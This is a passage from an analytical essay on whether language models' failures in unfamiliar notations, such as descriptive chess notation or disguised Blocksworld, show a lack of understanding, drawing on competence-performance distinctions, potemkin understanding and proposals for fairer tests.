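Marcus goes further and claims that language models never form a proper world model of anything. He says the only solid evidence to the contrary came from Othello, but Karvonen had found an internal representation of the board in small chess models the year before Marcus's essay. However, a similar model still missed checks when the plus sign that marks them was left out.

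### Explaining a notation and being fluent in it

Premise 1 depends on what it means to read a notation. In a weak sense, people can read a notation if they can explain its symbols and work out what an entry means. In a strong sense, they can also use it with little effort while they think about something else.

Premise 1, in the weak sense, is false of people. A pianist may know that the alto clef, which viola players use, puts middle C on the middle line. The pianist can name any note on the page after a moment's thought but probably can't play the piece at full speed. Nobody would conclude that the pianist doesn't understand music. People who could read every rule of a disguised Tower of Hanoi still took up to 16 times as long to solve it.

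In the strong sense, premise 1 is much more plausible, but premise 2 becomes hard to establish. The usual evidence shows only that a model can read a notation in the weak sense. For example, GPT-4 could usually name the next number in base 9, and GPT-4o could write out the correct table for a cipher. Neither result shows that the model could use the notation fluently. The obvious way to test fluency is to give the model a task in the notation, and the models failed at such tasks.

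The argument therefore works only if "read" means the same thing throughout. If premise 1 uses the strong sense and premise 2 uses the weak one, both premises may be true, but the conclusion does not follow.

Sceptics can repair the argument by changing premise 1 to the claim that anyone who understands a task can learn to do it in any notation they can decipher, given enough time and a little practice. This is close to what the fine-tuning researchers claimed about people. Under the new premise, a model's failure counts as evidence of a lack of understanding only if the model had that time and practice.

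Most of the failures reported in 2023 don't meet that condition. Mystery Blocksworld comes closer, because *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly improve GPT-4's planning. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 is the best example. It had practice, but it had little time because it answered without reasoning first.

Understanding a task should not require being able to do it in every possible notation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose that someone who understands a subject should also be able to answer natural rephrasings of the questions. A chess question in descriptive notation surely counts as a natural rephrasing, since generations of players used that notation. A Blocksworld problem that replaces "pick up" with "attack" less clearly counts, because nobody would phrase it that way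 except to make it harder.

### Has the model read the notation at all?

Some models do not satisfy premise 2 even in the weak sense. When given the disguised version of Blocksworld, the planner in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* wrote actions from the original, apparently ignoring the new vocabulary. Its failure shows that its training had made it narrow, but is little evidence of whether it could plan with new names if it did not ignore them.

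A model can also seem to have read something that it partly filled in from memory. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot faults in altered definitions. One definition described spare components that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". When those four words were deleted, GPT-5.2 restored the idea in its own paraphrase and marked the incomplete definition correct. Similarly, a model asked to explain descriptive notation may give an explanation from its training data, even if it has misread the key in the prompt.

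Deciphering an entry such as PxP in descriptive notation takes chess knowledge. If a model has a clear key and plenty of time but still can't do it, the failure counts against its grasp of chess. Sceptics have a stronger case here than with arbitrary new names, where a failed lookup may have nothing to do with the task.

### Competence and performance

A model may also fail at a task it is able to do. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability or knowledge, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines and illustrates it with babies. Babies may drop their favorite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer when researchers show them objects that float without support,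 apparently because they expected the objects to fall.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three things that can hide a language model's competence:

- The test may demand an extra skill. For example, models are often better at giving a grammatical sentence a higher probability than at saying which of two sentences is grammatical.
- The model may have too little room to compute, as when it has to answer immediately.
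- Another process inside the model may interfere, such as memorized answers that override a general method.

All three could affect a notation test. A model that has found the right bishop move must also write it correctly as B-QN5. A rare cipher takes more reasoning tokens than a common one. And a model that correctly represents the swap of `len` and `print` may still output the usual name by default.

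Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares a language model to a jury with no foreman, in which an expert's correct argument may lose the vote. One example is a small model that earlier researchers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always chose legal turns but did much worse when forced to make detours, and those researchers concluded that it was far from having learned the street map. But Queloz and Beckmann, in forthcoming work with Freitas, recovered an accurate map from the model's internal activity. The errors arose in locating the taxi on this map, because the signal for the taxi's position became too weak on unusual routes.

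This resembles a model that uses the same underlying ability for every notation but is poor at translating unfamiliar notation into a form it can use. But the taxi model shows only that this can happen, and testers would have to check for it separately in any model that fails in a new notation.

Sceptics reasonably object that if hidden competence can explain any failure, no failure could count against a model. Firestone proposes removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Researchers can do the same in a notation test by supplying a key, examples, the current position and enough tokens. GPT-4o's chess improved greatly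 with three examples and a repeated game record, so its earlier failures were poor evidence that it lacked the skill.

Kreinin argues that human lapses don't excuse a model's failures, because a person who did badly at a task would do well enough if offered a million dollars, whereas a model is always being tested. He also argues that prompting a model until it explains something correctly doesn't cancel its earlier wrong answer. This standard is fair for a product that has to be reliable, but it is too strict as a test of competence, because incentives don't give people more working memory, and a prompt can give a model more room to compute.

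*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the opposite danger, a double standard in which researchers dismiss people's mistakes as slips but treat every mistake by a model as ignorance. The remedy is to give people and models the same test, with the same instructions and practice. Millière and Rathkopf report that people had seemed better than models at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

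A failure on a re-encoded problem can be evidence, though not proof, that a model doesn't understand the task. The evidence is weaker if solvers who understand the task also often fail in that notation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a solver who understands the task fails 20% of the time and one who doesn't understand it fails 90% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the solver doesn't understand by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). If the notation is so awkward that even a solver who understands fails 80% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 (0.9 divided by 0.8).

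### What does success in the familiar notation prove?

Success can also be ambiguous evidence of understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a test in which models had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people. Other researchers found that words such as "not" often gave away the answer, and when they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. A model could similarly score well in algebraic chess notation by remembering openings.

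*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the most systematic argument that correct answers can be misleading evidence of understanding. The name refers to the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The paper starts from the fact that exams include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write the wrong kind of poem.

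Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

Keystone questions are a set, as small as possible, that a person can answer all correctly only by understanding the concept. A model might interpret the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

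"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, all released by early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognize, produce or edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing examples and 40% when editing them. They were wrong about 27% of the time when recognizing examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 is equivalent to random guessing.

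In one case, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme needs alternate lines to rhyme, then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person's understanding of a concept could produce this combination of answers.

These failures don't prove that the models lack understanding. People also state rules correctly and then break them, as the waitress puzzles showed, although rhyming two words strains memory far less than those puzzles do. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think people wouldn't make, but no human scores on the same tasks. Queloz and Beckmann object that GPT-4o knew the rule and could detect the error, but that this knowledge didn't control what it wrote, so its answers don't show an empty facade of understanding.

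The potemkin argument applies to failures in an unfamiliar notation as well as to successes in a familiar one. If a model's misunderstandings differ from people's, good moves in algebraic notation don't guarantee that it understands chess, even if they would for a person. But a failure in descriptive notation is usually taken so seriously because it would be strange in a person who played well, which also judges the model by a human standard. Sceptics can't reject that standard for successes and then rely on it for failures. They need evidence about how the model itself works, such as a comparison of its answers before and after one controlled change.

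The 2026 thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* concludes from inconsistent answers that high-scoring models lack a key part of robust, human-like understanding. The qualifier "human-like" matters because inconsistency is good evidence that a model doesn't understand something as people do, but weaker evidence that it doesn't understand it at all.

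### Kinds and degrees of understanding

In the argument's conclusion, understanding is something a model either has or lacks. Researchers who disagree about whether models understand may be using different standards. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

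Mitchell and Krakauer call brittleness a key indicator that earlier AI systems lacked understanding. They also suggest there may be several modes of understanding, suited to different problems. People form compact models of cause and effect from little data, while a language model may reach similar results through enormous numbers of statistical associations. If so, a large drop in performance in an unfamiliar notation would show that the model's mode of understanding is narrower than ours.

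*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding by what happens inside a model. A model has conceptual understanding if it represents different forms of a thing as the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it tracks facts as they change, and principled understanding if it uses a compact general method instead of memorized facts. In chess, these would roughly mean knowing that B and the word "bishop" refer to the same piece, knowing where the bishop is now, and having a rule for its moves that works on any board. A model could have such a rule and still fail in descriptive notation because it doesn't know what QN5 means.

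Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold on the model's behavior. Depth is how accurate and general the model's internal methods are, and hold is how reliably the model applies them and bases its answer on them. Patchy results may come from shallow knowledge or from deep knowledge that the model often fails to use, and the answers can look the same in both cases.

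This lets us describe a notation gap more precisely, but it could also make the claim of understanding too easy to defend. Saying that a model "understands chess in algebraic notation" may just be a flattering way of saying that it scores well in that notation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham avoid this problem by fixing the range of questions in advance. They require the average score to reach a passing grade, such as 0.7 out of 1, and ridiculous answers to be extremely rare, such as fewer than one in 1,000.

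By that standard, even the best chess-playing language model might fail in ordinary notation. On ChessBench LLM, about 0.2% of Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempts at a move are illegal. If every illegal move counts as ridiculous, that is twice the 0.1% limit. But the limit is only an example, and a fair test would also count how often people of similar strength try to play illegal moves. To be 95% confident that a model meets the limit, a tester would need about 3,000 random questions without a single ridiculous answer.

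### Solving a problem by translating it

Some models succeed in an unfamiliar notation only by translating the problem into a familiar one. People do the same, and recognizing that two descriptions refer to one problem is a large part of understanding it, so the need to translate doesn't show that these models understand only the familiar version.

A model can even translate internally. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes eight months after June. The model turned June into 6, added 8 with the same 28 neurons that it used for ordinary sums, and converted 14 back to February. Most people would probably do something similar, but the researchers had expected the model to use its representation of the 12 months as a cycle. Using the same addition step for different tasks explains how the model can handle months, weekdays and hours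 without learning addition separately for each.

A model that translates a chess game from descriptive to algebraic notation and then finds a good move has done the whole task. If a tester translates the game for it, a good move shows only what the model can do in algebraic notation.

Translation may also help only by giving the model access to a memorized solution, as may have happened when Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized disguised Blocksworld. But in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, the new names didn't reduce the number of problems that model solved any more in the domains it didn't recognize than in those it did, so recall can't explain all of its success.

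### The age of the evidence

Most of the failures that sceptics cite come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and some predictions based on them have held up poorly. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that couldn't solve a Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. Kreinin predicted that language models would never handle large code bases on their own, because they couldn't keep track of chess pieces. Coding agents have since made Kreinin's prediction look much too strong.

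In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. There were no published proofs to retrieve, so this is strong evidence against the view that models can only retrieve. It also shows that inferring a general limit from one simple puzzle is risky, because a system can do badly at a task people find easy and still do well at one they find very hard.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about notation. Mathematicians' usual notation is common in training data, and nobody has reported giving the same models the same conjectures in an invented one. Research mathematics often requires moving between representations, such as turning a geometric question into an algebraic one, so the proofs are some evidence of flexibility, but these representations are all familiar. To test for a notation gap, a researcher could take new problems of similar difficulty, replace every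 technical term and symbol with an invented one, supply the definitions, and compare success rates with the original and invented notation.

Direct evidence from 2026 is more mixed, and whether a model fails in unfamiliar notation now depends heavily on the model and the notation. The best models now cope well with disguised planning problems and shuffled alphabets, so premise 3 is barely true of them on those tasks. But models tested in March still did very badly in esoteric programming languages.

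The potemkin results need updating too. In one test, models produced an example of a concept and then judged in a separate conversation whether it was correct. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 is the score expected from guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, did worse at editing examples than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering.

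### Evidence that each side should accept

Sceptics should say in advance how small the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar notation would have to be to change their minds. A convincing test would use new problems in several invented notations, with a key for each, and no code tools. If a model did about as well on these as in the familiar notation, it would be hard to argue that it relied on retrieval. Sceptics shouldn't then move to a different failure, or decide that the system is no longer a real language model. Kreinin anticipates the second response and hopes that people arguing in good faith will avoid it.

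Those who credit models with understanding should say just as specifically what they think causes the failures. If they blame the token limit, they should predict that raising it will close the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar notations. If they blame difficulty reading the notation, they should predict that the model will succeed once it has translated each problem correctly. If the gap remains after these changes and a reasonable amount of practice, they should count it as evidence that the model's skill is tied to the familiar notation. If the model also does badly on new problems in the familiar notation, they should accept that its earlier success came largely from recall.
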